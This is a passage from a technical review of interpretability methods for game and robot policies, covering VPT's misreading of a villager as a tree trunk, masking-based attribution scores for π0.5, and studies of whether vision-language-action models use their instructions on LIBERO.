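Image classifiers often recognise an object by something that merely tends to appear with it. Jucys and colleagues used this idea to look for a scene that would fool VPT. In ordinary Minecraft villages, the agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but the villagers quickly ran away and the attacks stopped.

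The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak tree with a villager in brown clothes. They left the leaves and logs above it and put four invisible barriers around the villager to keep it in place. The agent headed for the villager most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes, it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

Leaves and trunks nearly always appear together in ordinary play, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent needs to see a trunk before it attacks. The villager-tree has leaves but no trunk, so it can help test this. Jucys and colleagues conclude that the agent mistakes the villager for a trunk, and the saliency maps are consistent with this because they highlight the leaves as an important cue. In a scene with both a real tree and a villager-tree, the saliency map gave only slightly more weight to the real tree.

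Another possible explanation is that the agent correctly recognised a tree from the real logs that remained overhead and punched where the trunk normally is. In the recorded episode, it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. Trying the same scene with an empty gap, a villager in another colour or no logs overhead would help distinguish between the explanations.

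As a possible fix, Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack the agent gave a probability below 99%. In a preliminary trial, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. The rule then caused it to get stuck trying to dig through the grass.

All of this concerns one checkpoint, and agents with similar scores can behave differently in unusual scenes. STEVE-1, a version of VPT that follows written instructions, made a comparable mistake when it was told to chop trees in a village and spent several minutes demolishing a house. *MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) provides 140 versions of VPT fine-tuned with the same settings but different training randomness, which lets researchers check how much such behaviour varies. All of them start from VPT, so researchers cannot use them to test whether repeating VPT's original training would produce the same mistake.

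### Steering an agent to places it does not go

Jucys and colleagues built their unusual scene by hand. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead use a second policy to bring the agent to new states. They run the agent normally, pause at a random step, let an exploration policy act for a fixed number of steps, and then return control to the agent. The agent could reach all of these states by taking valid actions.

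Frost and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world with four connected rooms. An agent that always starts in the top-left room and heads straight for the goal may never enter some of the other rooms, no matter how many rollouts one watches. The world was simple enough that they could write an exploration policy by hand that covered all reachable positions evenly.

Each online participant watched ten videos of the agent, then answered ten questions about what it would do from a different starting position. One group saw random rollouts, another saw rollouts containing the agent's most confident decisions, and the third saw the agent continue from the positions the exploration policy had chosen.

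| Videos shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour from three options | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Most confident decisions | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| After exploration | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Only the improvement on the first task was statistically significant, and each group had just ten people. Guessing would have given 33.3%, so the exploration videos did little more than prevent the wrong impression the other videos gave. In that task, the agent usually succeeded in the videos of ordinary rollouts but failed from the new starting position. One of the wrong options showed a policy that always succeeded, and participants who had seen only successes may well have chosen it. Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

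The study used videos rather than attribution scores, but attribution scores averaged over ordinary rollouts would not cover rooms the agent never enters either. The method also works for policies trained by imitation, so one could measure attribution after control returns from the exploration policy to the imitation-trained policy.

### Chosen states and states an agent drifts into

The villager-tree is as unlike ordinary Minecraft as a close-up of a wall is unlike ALFRED's demonstrations. The difference is that the researchers chose it to test an idea and can compare it with an ordinary tree. If s is the ordinary scene and s′ a copy with one thing changed, the test measures

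π(a | s′) − π(a | s),

the change in the probability of action a. This difference does not depend on how often either scene occurs, so a time limit or a long stuck episode cannot distort it.

A failing agent's states seldom allow a comparison in which only one input changes. By the time a household agent is pressed against a wall, its camera image, previous action and memory have all changed, so a high attribution score for the previous action could be due to any of these changes.

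However, a chosen scene doesn't show how often a failure will occur in practice. The 30% applies only to episodes with a trapped villager under a tree, and averaging those episodes with ordinary play would make the result depend on how many of them the researchers ran. Researchers need rollouts to find out where an agent usually fails. They can then take a frame from just before a common failure, change one input and see whether the agent still makes the same mistake.

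## Masking camera images in recorded robot episodes

A researcher can also hide part of one camera image in a recording and check which action the policy then outputs. Hanxin Zhang and colleagues at the University of Leicester used this method in *Embodied Interpretability* to measure how much a VLA depends on the background of a scene, such as a shadow behind the cups it is stacking. Daniel Hao, who supervised the work, explains in the university's *Computer scientists to unveil ‘sense check’ for AI robots at prestigious conference* that the motive was that a robot may perform well by using a visual shortcut that fails once its surroundings change.

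The Leicester team define their score under teacher forcing, so the robot never executes an action predicted from a masked image, and compounding errors do not affect the score.

### From blurred patches to a score

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) hides many parts of the image at once. For one moment in an episode, the computation has five steps:

1. The policy predicts an action a* from the full camera images.
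2. A program draws a random mask on a 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability p, and enlarges the mask to the size of the image.
3. The kept cells stay sharp, and a blurred copy of the image fills the others.
4. The policy predicts an action â from the altered image, and the program records the squared change δ = ‖â − a*‖².
5. After N masks, each place in the image receives the sum of δ over the masks that hid it, divided by the expected number of such masks.

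As a formula, the score of place i is

S_i = (1 / (N(1 − p))) · Σ_k (1 − m_ik) · δ_k,

where m_ik is 1 if mask k keeps place i and 0 if it hides it. The team repeat this every few frames and interpolate in between. With their setting of 100 masks, one moment takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so the method suits analysis after the fact.

In the algorithm, a* is the policy's own prediction, although it is called the ground-truth action in an appendix. Like the score Jain and colleagues used, ISS therefore explains the action the policy would take, even where the expert took a different one.

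The setting p = 0.3 is ambiguous. By the formula, each mask blurs about 70% of the image, but the team's table of settings lists p as the "mask ratio", which suggests 30%. The difference matters because a place with no influence still gets a positive score. Suppose only the cell showing the gripper affects the action, and blurring it always gives δ = 1. Under the 70% reading, the gripper's expected score is 1 and every other cell's is 0.7, because 70% of the masks that hide another cell also hide the gripper. The team note that such scores are valid for ranking places, and the gripper does rank first here, but the scores would be badly misleading as a measure of how much each place matters.

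### Squared error in place of KL divergence

In the formal definition, ISS is not a squared distance. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the policy's action distributions with and without the hidden input. The team replace it with squared error by assuming that the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with the same fixed spread σ in every direction. Hiding something then only moves the mean, from μ₁ to μ₂, and

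KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²).

If σ is 1 cm, moving the mean by 1 cm gives a divergence of 0.5 and moving it by 2 cm gives 2. Squared error differs from the divergence only by a constant factor, so ranking the parts of the image by either gives the same order.

The policy in the experiments, π0.5, instead uses flow matching, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can represent several different actions at once. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, two predictions from the same image might go in opposite directions and produce a large δ without any masking. Starting every prediction from the same noise would prevent this. The team's derivation treats δ as fully determined by the mask, so it implicitly requires the same starting noise.

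The paper acknowledges that the substitution fails when a policy has several distinct options, but argues that its tasks have one dominant movement path. It supports this with plots of the gripper's path in four tasks, all of which the policy was trained on. The argument is weaker for new tasks, where the policy is more likely to be split between options.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To summarise a heatmap in one number, the team divide each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and everything else. They call the last group nuisance regions, which include walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The simulator labels every pixel, so nobody has to draw the boundaries by hand.

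The Nuisance Mass Ratio at k (NMR@k) is the share of the most important k% of the image that lies in nuisance regions, averaged over frames.

| Patches | Region | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper (1 patch) | Robot | 12 |
| Shadow on the wall (1) | Nuisance | 9 |
| Cup (1) | Task | 8 |
| Table beside the cup (1) | Task | 7 |
| Rest of the arm and table (4) | Robot and task | 4 |
| Rest of the wall (12) | Nuisance | 4 |

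The top 10% consists of the gripper and the shadow, so NMR@10 is 1/2. NMR@5 is 0 because the top 5% contains only the gripper, and NMR@20 is 1/4.

This calculation follows the appendix on results, which picks the highest-scoring pixels. The definition in the main text instead collects locations until they account for k% of the total score. The scores here add up to 100 and the gripper alone exceeds 10, so that definition gives an NMR@10 of 0. Another appendix divides the total score in the nuisance regions by the overall total, which gives 0.57. Most of that comes from the plain wall, whose patches could each score 4 without having any influence.

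*Embodied Interpretability* describes an NMR near zero as ideal, but a good policy can have a higher value because much of the image is background. Thirteen of the 20 patches above are nuisance, so scores assigned at random would give 0.65 on average. In one of the paper's examples, the policy closes a jar while the researchers disturb the image in four ways. At the same moment in the episode, NMR@10 is between 0.02 and 0.15 for the wrist camera and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the front camera. The policy may use the two views differently, or the front camera may show more of the room.

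### Success on 41 tasks

The experiment uses AGNOSTOS, a benchmark that *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduced to test whether robot policies can do tasks they were not trained on. It has 18 training tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, and 23 new tasks. Thirteen of the new tasks share some objects or movements with the training tasks, such as handling cups. The other ten, which include scooping with a spatula and watering plants, share neither.

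The Leicester team fine-tuned π0.5 on the 3,600 demonstrations of the training tasks and used 575 recorded episodes, 25 for each new task, for evaluation. They measured success by running the policy on all 41 tasks in newly generated scenes in the RLBench simulator, with 25 trials for each of five random seeds. The policy succeeded in about 59% of trials on the trained tasks and 24% on the new ones.

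Each data point in the main result is one task under one seed, which gives 205 points. NMR@10 and success have a correlation of −0.77, so the policy tends to fail more on tasks where it responds more to the background. The team tried cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20%, and −0.77 is the strongest correlation of the five. The other four are shown as scatter plots in the appendix, where the team describes the relation as slightly weaker at 1% and 20% but gives no coefficients in the text.

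The small number of independent observations is probably a bigger problem than choosing the best of five cut-offs. On five of the trained tasks where the policy sometimes failed, all five seeds gave the same success rate. For example, the policy put groceries in a cupboard in 28% of trials with every seed. Independent sets of 25 trials with that success rate would typically vary by about nine percentage points, so the seeds do not look like independent repetitions. If the 41 tasks are the independent observations instead, and the correlation between their averages is also −0.77, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.87 to −0.61. The relation is still strong, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

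According to the conference's lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability*, robots that relied more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments. But the experiment compares a single policy across tasks, so it does not test whether a policy with a lower NMR performs better than one with a higher NMR on the same task.

### Did the scores come from recordings or rollouts?

The team seem to have scored recorded episodes. The definition of ISS averages over expert trajectories, they describe their experiments as strictly offline, and they replayed every episode in the dataset to get the region labels that NMR needs.

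Other details suggest that the scores came from rollouts. According to the account of the correlation, the team ran 25 trials per task and seed, then computed both the success rate and ISS. Scores from a fixed set of recordings would differ between seeds only because of the random masks. The opening figure contrasts a failed attempt to stack cups, with attribution on the background, and a successful one, with attribution on the gripper and cups. The project page for *Embodied Interpretability* presents the method as a way to explain trials after they happen, and labels its video clips by seed and outcome. A failed attempt by the policy can only come from a rollout, so the team evidently scored at least a few rollouts. It is unclear which kind of episode produced the 205 points.

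The answer affects what the correlation means. A score from a recording cannot be a consequence of the policy's failure, because the policy never had control. A score from a rollout can be. Suppose the policy has an NMR of 0.2 while it makes progress and 0.5 once it has lost hold of the cup, and that it spends half of every failed rollout in the second condition. A failure then averages 0.35 and a success 0.2. For a task with success rate r, the average over episodes is

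0.2r + 0.35(1 − r) = 0.35 − 0.15r.

Across tasks, the correlation between NMR and success would be exactly −1, even though the policy responds to the background in the same way whenever it is in the same condition. Either reporting the correlation for recordings alone or scoring only the frames before each rollout first goes wrong would settle whether the published correlation arises this way.

### Within the trained tasks and within the new ones

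New tasks have lower success rates, and their unfamiliar backgrounds might also receive more attribution. A correlation across all 41 tasks could then come almost entirely from the difference between new tasks and the rest. The success rates in *Embodied Interpretability* can be used to check how much of the correlation this difference explains.

The difference between trained and new tasks cannot fully explain the relationship between NMR and success. Whether a task is trained or new has a correlation of 0.48 with success, which accounts for 23% of the variance. NMR accounts for 59% (0.77 squared). A linear prediction from both must do at least as well as NMR alone, so NMR must explain at least 36 of the 77 percentage points that the grouping leaves unexplained. This is equivalent to a correlation of at least 0.68 in size after removing the difference between the groups.

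However, the published numbers imply a relation only among the trained tasks, not among the new ones, where a prediction would be most useful. About two thirds of the remaining variance is among the trained tasks, where success ranges from 0% to 100%. If the correlation there were −0.84 or stronger, the overall figure could still be −0.77 with no correlation among the new tasks. The new tasks vary too little in success to produce the overall figure by themselves, so the correlation among the trained tasks cannot be zero.

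The team do not report the correlation within each group. For the 23 new tasks, it would depend heavily on one, pulling a USB stick out of a computer. The policy succeeds at this in 98% of trials, although the task supposedly shares nothing with its training, and this task alone accounts for about two fifths of the group's variance in success.

Even if NMR and success were related within both groups, the reason would remain unclear. The policy never managed to put a ring on a peg, place cups on a holder or fit shapes into a sorter, all tasks that demand precision, despite 200 demonstrations of each. If these tasks also involve small objects, more of the image is background, which raises NMR whether or not the background misleads the policy. Subtracting the nuisance share of the image from each task's NMR would help separate the effect of object size from that of a misleading background. A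 more direct test would change only the background and check whether success falls, and whether it falls most on tasks with high NMR.

### Stable and faithful heatmaps

The team also compared ISS with two heatmaps that take less computation, one based on attention weights and the other on the size of the network's internal signal for each patch. In the first test, they added noise to the nuisance regions and measured the cosine similarity between each heatmap before and after, where 1 means identical patterns. ISS scored 0.995, attention 0.959 and signal size 0.999. The test was lenient because it used only the 200 episodes whose actions changed least when noise covered the whole image.

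Cosine similarity is also a weak test of whether two heatmaps differ when their minimum scores are high. In the earlier example, one cell scores 1 and the other 48 score 0.7. If the important cell moved from the gripper to a spot on the wall, the two heatmaps would have a similarity of 0.996. If the masks hid 30% of the image instead of 70%, the similarity would be 0.91.

The second test is more informative. The team distorted the nuisance regions of 1,000 episodes by changing their texture, warping them or blurring patches, and checked whether larger changes in the heatmap came with larger changes in the predicted action. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for signal size. ISS has an advantage because it is computed from the predicted actions, while the other two heatmaps come from the part of the network that processes images before the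 network combines them with the instruction.

### Expert recordings of unfamiliar tasks

Jain and colleagues chose expert trajectories to keep the inputs within the training distribution. On the 23 new tasks in AGNOSTOS, expert trajectories fall outside that distribution. For example, π0.5 saw no spatula during fine-tuning, so even a faultless demonstration of scooping with one is out of distribution.

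The Leicester team tried 20 settings in their search for the best number of masks. At the setting they chose, masking changed the predicted action by an average squared error of 0.0010 on trained tasks and 0.0064 on new ones. Across all 20 settings, the figure for new tasks was about five to eleven times as high. Masking evidently disturbs the policy more on new tasks, but those tasks also require different movements, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

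The problem can get worse in a long recording of a new task. π0.5 never succeeded at scooping in 125 trials, yet under teacher forcing it would receive the images from the end of a successful scoop. It did not train on those states and does not reach them on its own, so its response to a blurred patch there is as doubtful a sign of a learned habit as a gradient computed in front of a wall.

Rollouts can be more familiar to the policy than expert recordings. The policy took meat off a grill successfully in all 125 trials, so its episodes on that task are probably closer to the training data than an expert's recording of the spatula. Newness is also a matter of degree, since π0.5 had learned from other robot data before the fine-tuning. That may be why π0.5 had so little trouble with the USB stick.

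Researchers who want familiar expert states therefore need recordings of trained tasks, preferably recordings they kept out of training. For any other recording, they can check familiarity frame by frame, by comparing the policy's predicted action with the recorded one, or the image with its nearest neighbour in the training data. The first check can miss unfamiliar frames where the policy predicts the right action by chance, and the second depends on the similarity measure.

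## Whether robots use their instructions: demonstrations and rollouts compared

Researchers can change a robot's instruction just as they can blur part of its camera image. If the arm moves the same way whatever the wording, the policy has probably inferred the task from the scene. Jain and colleagues found that language received some of the attribution in household agents, but this does not show what an agent would do with different words.

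Two 2026 studies examined whether robot policies use their instructions, testing several policies including π0.5, the VLA that the Leicester team used. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions that accompany recorded demonstrations and measured the effect on the next predicted movement. Some wording changes had a strong effect. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, changed instructions and internal activations while the policies controlled the robots, in over 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated. They found that π0.5 often completes its task without any instruction.

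### The LIBERO benchmark

Both studies use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm that Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Grant and colleagues use four suites of ten tasks each:

- Goal has ten different tasks in one shared scene, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove.
- Object has pick-and-place tasks with varied objects.
- Spatial has tasks that depend on where objects are in relation to each other.
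- LIBERO-10, also called Long, has longer tasks of mixed kinds, such as putting one mug on the left plate and another on the right plate.

With normal instructions, recent policies complete most of these tasks. In tests by Grant and colleagues, average success was 95.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 95.2% for X-VLA, 89.9% for π0.5, 83.9% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and 67.3% for the much smaller SmolVLA. These scores depend on familiar object arrangements. When the objects start in different positions, as in the LIBERO-PRO variant, π0.5's success falls from 92–98% to 8–38%, depending on the suite.

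### Five ways to change an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi drew 10,000 steps at random from 378 LIBERO-10 demonstrations, which contain about 101,000 steps in total. They tested versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 already trained on LIBERO-10's objects and tasks.

An edit to the instruction "put the mug on the left plate" might replace "mug" with a synonym such as "cup", a broader term such as "drinking vessel", or an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, such as "kayak". Another might change "left" to "right". The most drastic edit deleted the whole instruction. The images, joint positions and demonstrated action stayed the same each time.

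### Activation patching and attribution patching

Each of the two policies has a vision-language model, which reads the images and the instruction, and an action expert, a second network that turns the result into movements. Wulff and Cangelosi wanted to know which layers of the action expert carry the effect of a changed instruction.

Activation patching measures this directly. For one recorded step, let a_clean and a_corrupt be the activations of layer ℓ with the original and the altered instruction. The effect of putting a_clean back into that layer during the altered run is

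AcP(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt),

where M measures the policy's error. Suppose the altered instruction raises the error from 0.2 to 0.5, and restoring one layer brings it down to 0.3. That layer's effect is −0.2.

The error M comes from flow matching, the method by which both policies generate movements. During training, a program mixes a recorded chunk of actions, x₁, with random noise, x₀:

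x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The action expert receives the mixture and predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. M is the squared error of this prediction.

Under this definition, the policy receives part of the demonstrated action as input. At t = 0.9, the mixture is 90% demonstrated action, so the network can often identify which movement to complete, with or without an instruction. In a rollout, the policy starts from pure noise, so M may understate how much the instruction influences the movements the policy would generate by itself.

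Attribution patching estimates these effects for all layers at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

AP(ℓ) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt)ᵀ · ∇M.

The gradient ∇M contains the slope of the error with respect to each activation in the altered run. The formula multiplies each slope by the change in that activation and adds up the products. This works well if the error changes almost linearly between the altered and original activations.

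A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose a layer has a single activation a, the policy outputs a², and the demonstrated output is 1. The original instruction gives a = 1 and the altered one gives a = −0.01. Restoring the original activation lowers the squared error from almost 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1.00. But the slope of the squared error at a = −0.01 is only about 0.04 and the activation changes by 1.01, so the estimate is +0.04, which has the wrong sign and is far too small in magnitude.

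### Direction words and absent objects

In attribution patching, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers of both policies, especially in layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T N1.7. Deleting the instruction also had a strong effect, and in GR00T's late layers its effect was the largest. GR00T responded more than π0.5 overall.

Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, replacing a noun with "kayak" or "trombone" had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. Wulff and Cangelosi had expected a large effect, because the altered instruction asks for something the robot cannot do. The policy could be relying on the image when a word matches nothing in the scene, or it could be making little use of nouns in general. However, GR00T responded more to changed nouns than to changed verbs, while π0.5 responded slightly more to changed verbs.

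When reversing direction words, Wulff and Cangelosi left out the steps whose instructions contain none. The average for reversed directions therefore covers only some of the tasks, while the average for the empty instruction covers all ten. This weakens the comparison between direction words and other changes, because any change to the instruction may matter more in the tasks with direction words. Scoring the empty instruction on only the steps whose instructions contain a direction word would settle this.

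They also measured how much each change altered the policies' internal representations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations by checking whether the same inputs lie close together in both. Reversing a direction left this pattern almost unchanged in GR00T, despite its large effect on the error. "Left" and "right" occur in similar sentences, so a network may represent them similarly and still turn the small difference into a different movement. Measuring only how much the activations change would have missed one of the most influential parts of the instruction.

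### Where the gradient estimate fails

Estimates from attribution patching agreed closely with exact activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (r = 0.089, p = 0.49). The published p-values are consistent with 98 pairs of values for GR00T and 63 for π0.5. These counts would match seven kinds of change at each of 14 layers in GR00T and nine in π0.5, if changes to nouns and verbs count separately. The correlations therefore seem to compare averages for whole layers, not individual steps.

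The estimated and exact effects differ most strikingly for direction words. In four layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of reversing a direction was between +0.0002 and +0.0013, while the exact effect was between −0.05 and −0.35. The exact effect was at least 38 times as large and had the opposite sign, much as in the example with a². Leaving out direction words raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but hardly changed r.

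By the formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original activation reduces the error, as expected if the original direction word helps the policy. The positive estimates would mean that the reversed word gave a better prediction. Wulff and Cangelosi interpret negative scores in the late layers the opposite way, so the sizes of the effects are easier to interpret than their signs.

The exact runs still support the conclusion that direction words matter to π0.5. But they show that a gradient score can be badly wrong even on expert trajectories, which contain no stuck or unfamiliar states. Checking some layers with exact patching is therefore worthwhile whichever states a study uses.

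### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues judge a change by what the robot then does. In their best-known experiment, they record the activations of π0.5's action expert during a successful episode of task A. They then put the robot in the scene of task B and, at every prediction, replace the live activations with those recorded in A. A more general version mixes the two:

h = (1 − α)·h_live + α·h_recorded.

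The main experiment uses α = 1, which discards the live activations completely, in the last two of the expert's 18 layers.

To decide which task the robot is doing, they compare its actions with ordinary rollouts of both tasks:

Δ = cos(action, action in A) − cos(action, action in B).

The cosine is 1 if two movements have the same direction and −1 if they are opposite. A positive Δ counts as an override, meaning the recorded task has displaced the one that belongs to the scene. An episode is a tie if the two cosines differ by no more than 0.05.

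π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. This figure includes ties, so even a tiny positive Δ counts as an override. Since only 0.3% of the episodes were ties, the rule makes little difference for π0.5. It matters much more for OpenVLA-OFT, where about a fifth were ties. Its override rate is 77.9% with ties included and 96.4% without them.

The 99.6% is weak evidence about whether π0.5 relies more on images or on words. The recorded activations replace the output of the final layers, so the live image and instruction can barely influence the action. The experiment therefore comes close to replaying the action from task A, and Grant and colleagues report that the policy outputs exactly that action if they also reuse task A's starting noise.

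A test on a real arm supports the same conclusion. With injected activations, the arm reached for the object's recorded position in all 50 trials, even though the object had been moved 10 to 15 cm away. Without them, the same policy reached the moved object, so it normally uses the camera to find its target.

Weaker injections are more informative. At α = 0.25, only 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, but success at task B fell from 34 of 35 to 19 of 35. At α = 0.5, 34 of 35 followed task A. Injecting a random vector of the same size made the robot fail more often without making it do task A. The robot's behavior resembled task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is about the rate expected by chance.

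### Rollouts with an empty instruction

Grant and colleagues also tested whether a policy needs its instruction by deleting the instruction and letting the robot attempt the task. They tested π0.5 in one batch of 50 rollouts per suite and another of 500. The table also includes X-VLA, which processes the scene and the instruction with a different vision-language model.

| Suite | π0.5, normal instruction | π0.5, empty (50 rollouts) | π0.5, empty (500 rollouts) | X-VLA, normal instruction | X-VLA, empty |
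|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 93.2% | 6% | 5.8% | 98.8% | 10% |
| Object | 87.6% | 22% | 31.6% | 98.8% | 60% |
| Spatial | 92.8% | 62% | 55.0% | 95.6% | 48% |
| LIBERO-10 | 86.0% | not in this batch | 56.6% | 87.6% | 28% |

The Goal result follows largely from the suite's design. All ten tasks share a scene, so the opening image does not reveal which one to do. Without an instruction, whatever a robot does will match the right task one time in ten on average, unless it completes several tasks in one episode. A success rate near 90% with the instruction is strong evidence that π0.5 uses it. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 the instruction for a different Goal task, success at the original task fell from 91.5% to 0%.

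In the other suites, the scene can reveal more of the task, and the robot succeeds more often without an instruction. The current version of the study, dated 13 October 2026, reports that all five VLAs encode the instruction, but four of them give it less weight than vision when the scene alone identifies the goal.

Wulff and Cangelosi cite the study for the stronger claim that fine-tuned policies are "effectively vision-only". Their paper is dated 8 October, so they were citing an earlier version of the study, which described π0.5's behaviour as unaffected by the instruction. The 5.8% on Goal contradicts that description.

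Grant and colleagues base their claim partly on another injection experiment. They recorded activations from the vision-language model in successful episodes and inserted them into rollouts with an empty instruction. This recovered 88% of the lost success on Goal, 69% on Object and 62% on Spatial, bringing success rates to about 80%, 70% and 78%. The improvement on Spatial could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

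The inserted activations came from successful episodes with normal instructions, and the vision-language model processes words and images together. The activations, which Wulff and Cangelosi describe as visual, therefore also contain information about the instruction, so the recovery does not show that vision alone is enough.

A later experiment isolates the instruction better. Grant and colleagues replaced each Goal instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 succeeded in only 12 of 150 rollouts. They then restored the activations at the positions of the instruction's words, using averages from rollouts with the real instruction. Successes rose to 137, almost the same as the 139 with the real instruction. A random change of matching size gave 6 successes, and activations from another task gave 2. This is activation patching in a closed loop, where the measure is whether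 the robot finishes the task. Wulff and Cangelosi also restore activations from the original instruction, but they measure the error of one prediction.

### How both results can hold

A policy can respond strongly when the direction in its instruction is reversed and still succeed with no instruction. Suppose a robot chooses between two plates by adding scores from the image and the words, then using a softmax to turn the total into a probability. The mug went on the left plate in every demonstration of this scene, so the image contributes 3 in favour of the left. The word "left" adds 4 to that score, and "right" subtracts 4.

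| Instruction | Total evidence for the left plate | Probability of choosing the left plate |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 7 | 99.9% |
| Empty | 3 | 95% |
| "Right" | −1 | 27% |

Deleting the instruction hardly changes this robot's behaviour, so a rollout test with an empty instruction would suggest that its policy relies on vision. But the robot prefers a different plate when the direction in the instruction is reversed, so a test with altered words would suggest that the same policy relies on language.

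The choice of states also matters, because in a demonstration the arm is always on its way to completing the right task, and after a while its position alone may reveal which task that is. An average LIBERO-10 demonstration lasts about 267 steps. If a policy needed the instruction only during the first 20, just 7.5% of randomly chosen steps would show an effect, yet a wrong choice in those 20 steps could still make a rollout fail. Reporting attribution separately for the opening steps would reveal this pattern. Some LIBERO-10 tasks have two parts, however, and the robot may need the instruction again after finishing the first.

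Success rates can also miss a response that would show up in the error on a single step. If an altered word shifts the gripper by a centimetre, the robot may correct this after the next camera image and still complete the task. But a small shift at the moment of grasping may make it drop the mug. Success rates do avoid the problem of stuck steps, because each rollout counts once.

As with a blacked-out camera frame, however, a policy given an empty instruction or meaningless filler may fail because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. In the Goal suite, the missing information is enough to explain the failure, because the scene doesn't identify the task. In the other suites, both causes may contribute.

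The two studies had similar results for nouns. Grant and colleagues changed the name of the object in the instruction and recorded the gripper's final position. Across 460 rollouts in Goal, Object and Spatial, they found no statistically significant effect, although they consider the 60 rollouts in Spatial too few for that test. This fits the weak effect of absent objects in the demonstrations. In Goal, the rest of the instruction may still have identified the task, which would explain why an entirely different instruction had such a large effect there.

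### The two studies on LIBERO-10

LIBERO-10 is the one suite that both studies used, and π0.5 is the one policy.

| | Wulff and Cangelosi | Grant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | 10,000 random steps from demonstrations | States the policy reached in 500 rollouts |
| Change to the instruction | Five kinds, from synonyms to deletion | Deletion |
| Outcome | Error against the demonstrated action | Completion of the task |
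| Result for π0.5 | Strong effect of reversed directions and deletion, weak effect of absent objects | 56.6% success, compared with 86.0% normally |

Deleting the instruction is the only change in both columns, and the two results are compatible. Deletion affected the predicted movements on recorded steps and lowered π0.5's success rate in rollouts by about 29 percentage points. π0.5 therefore uses its instructions on LIBERO-10, but can often succeed without them.

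The size of that loss is less certain than one might expect from 500 rollouts, because success depends heavily on the starting positions. On one LIBERO-10 task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting positions in one range of random seeds, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. An exact comparison would require running the policy from the same starting positions with and without the instruction.

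The evidence on GR00T is harder to combine. Wulff and Cangelosi found that GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to language than π0.5. In the rollouts by Grant and colleagues, GR00T N1.5 seemed less sensitive on LIBERO-10, where its success fell from 75.0% to an average of 61.7% over several altered instructions. But N1.5 and N1.7 have different vision-language models, and the studies altered the instructions differently. The size of an effect on the flow-matching error also depends on each network's internal scale, so a larger effect for one policy need not mean a larger change in the robot's behavior.

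Injection gives an unclear result on LIBERO-10, which the 99.6% does not include. Grant and colleagues found that 23 of 24 episodes followed the recorded task when judged by the direction of the movements, but only 11 did when judged by the shape of the whole path. They attribute the difference to injected rollouts that ended early, which made the paths look more like those of shorter tasks, a problem that cannot arise with a single recorded step.

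### Did the robot follow the new instruction?

If a demonstration puts the mug on the left plate and the instruction is changed to name the right plate, the robot may go to the right plate, stop halfway or knock over the mug. Each of these raises the error against the demonstration. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their results show that language influences the action, but not that the policy interprets it correctly. They write that closed-loop rollouts would test whether the policy uses the instruction appropriately. They also suggest comparing the prediction with an action that fits the altered instruction, such as one from a demonstration with the right plate.

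Rollouts with new instructions suggest that policies often follow them poorly. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives policies a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene. All the policies tested did badly and tended to carry out the task they had learned for that scene. So even if the word "right" has a large effect on a policy's prediction error, that is not enough evidence that the policy will put the mug on the right plate.

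The choice of instruction also determines what success means in such a test. *CounterAlign* (2026) evaluates policies based on π0.5 with two kinds of altered instruction from LIBERO-PRO. One rewords the instruction without changing its meaning, and the other changes the task. A robot that ignores language would pass the first test as easily as the original benchmark, but fail the second. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a test that replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Success there would show that the robot can infer the task from the scene, but not that it would ignore a more specific command.

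## Whether a changed action changes the outcome

Wulff and Cangelosi measured how a changed instruction alters the next predicted movement, but an input can affect a movement without affecting the result. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent crossing a city turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. Both routes are equally short, so the sign strongly affects the decision to turn left but not how soon the agent arrives. Beechey and Şimşek therefore distinguish explaining how an agent acts from explaining what its actions lead to.

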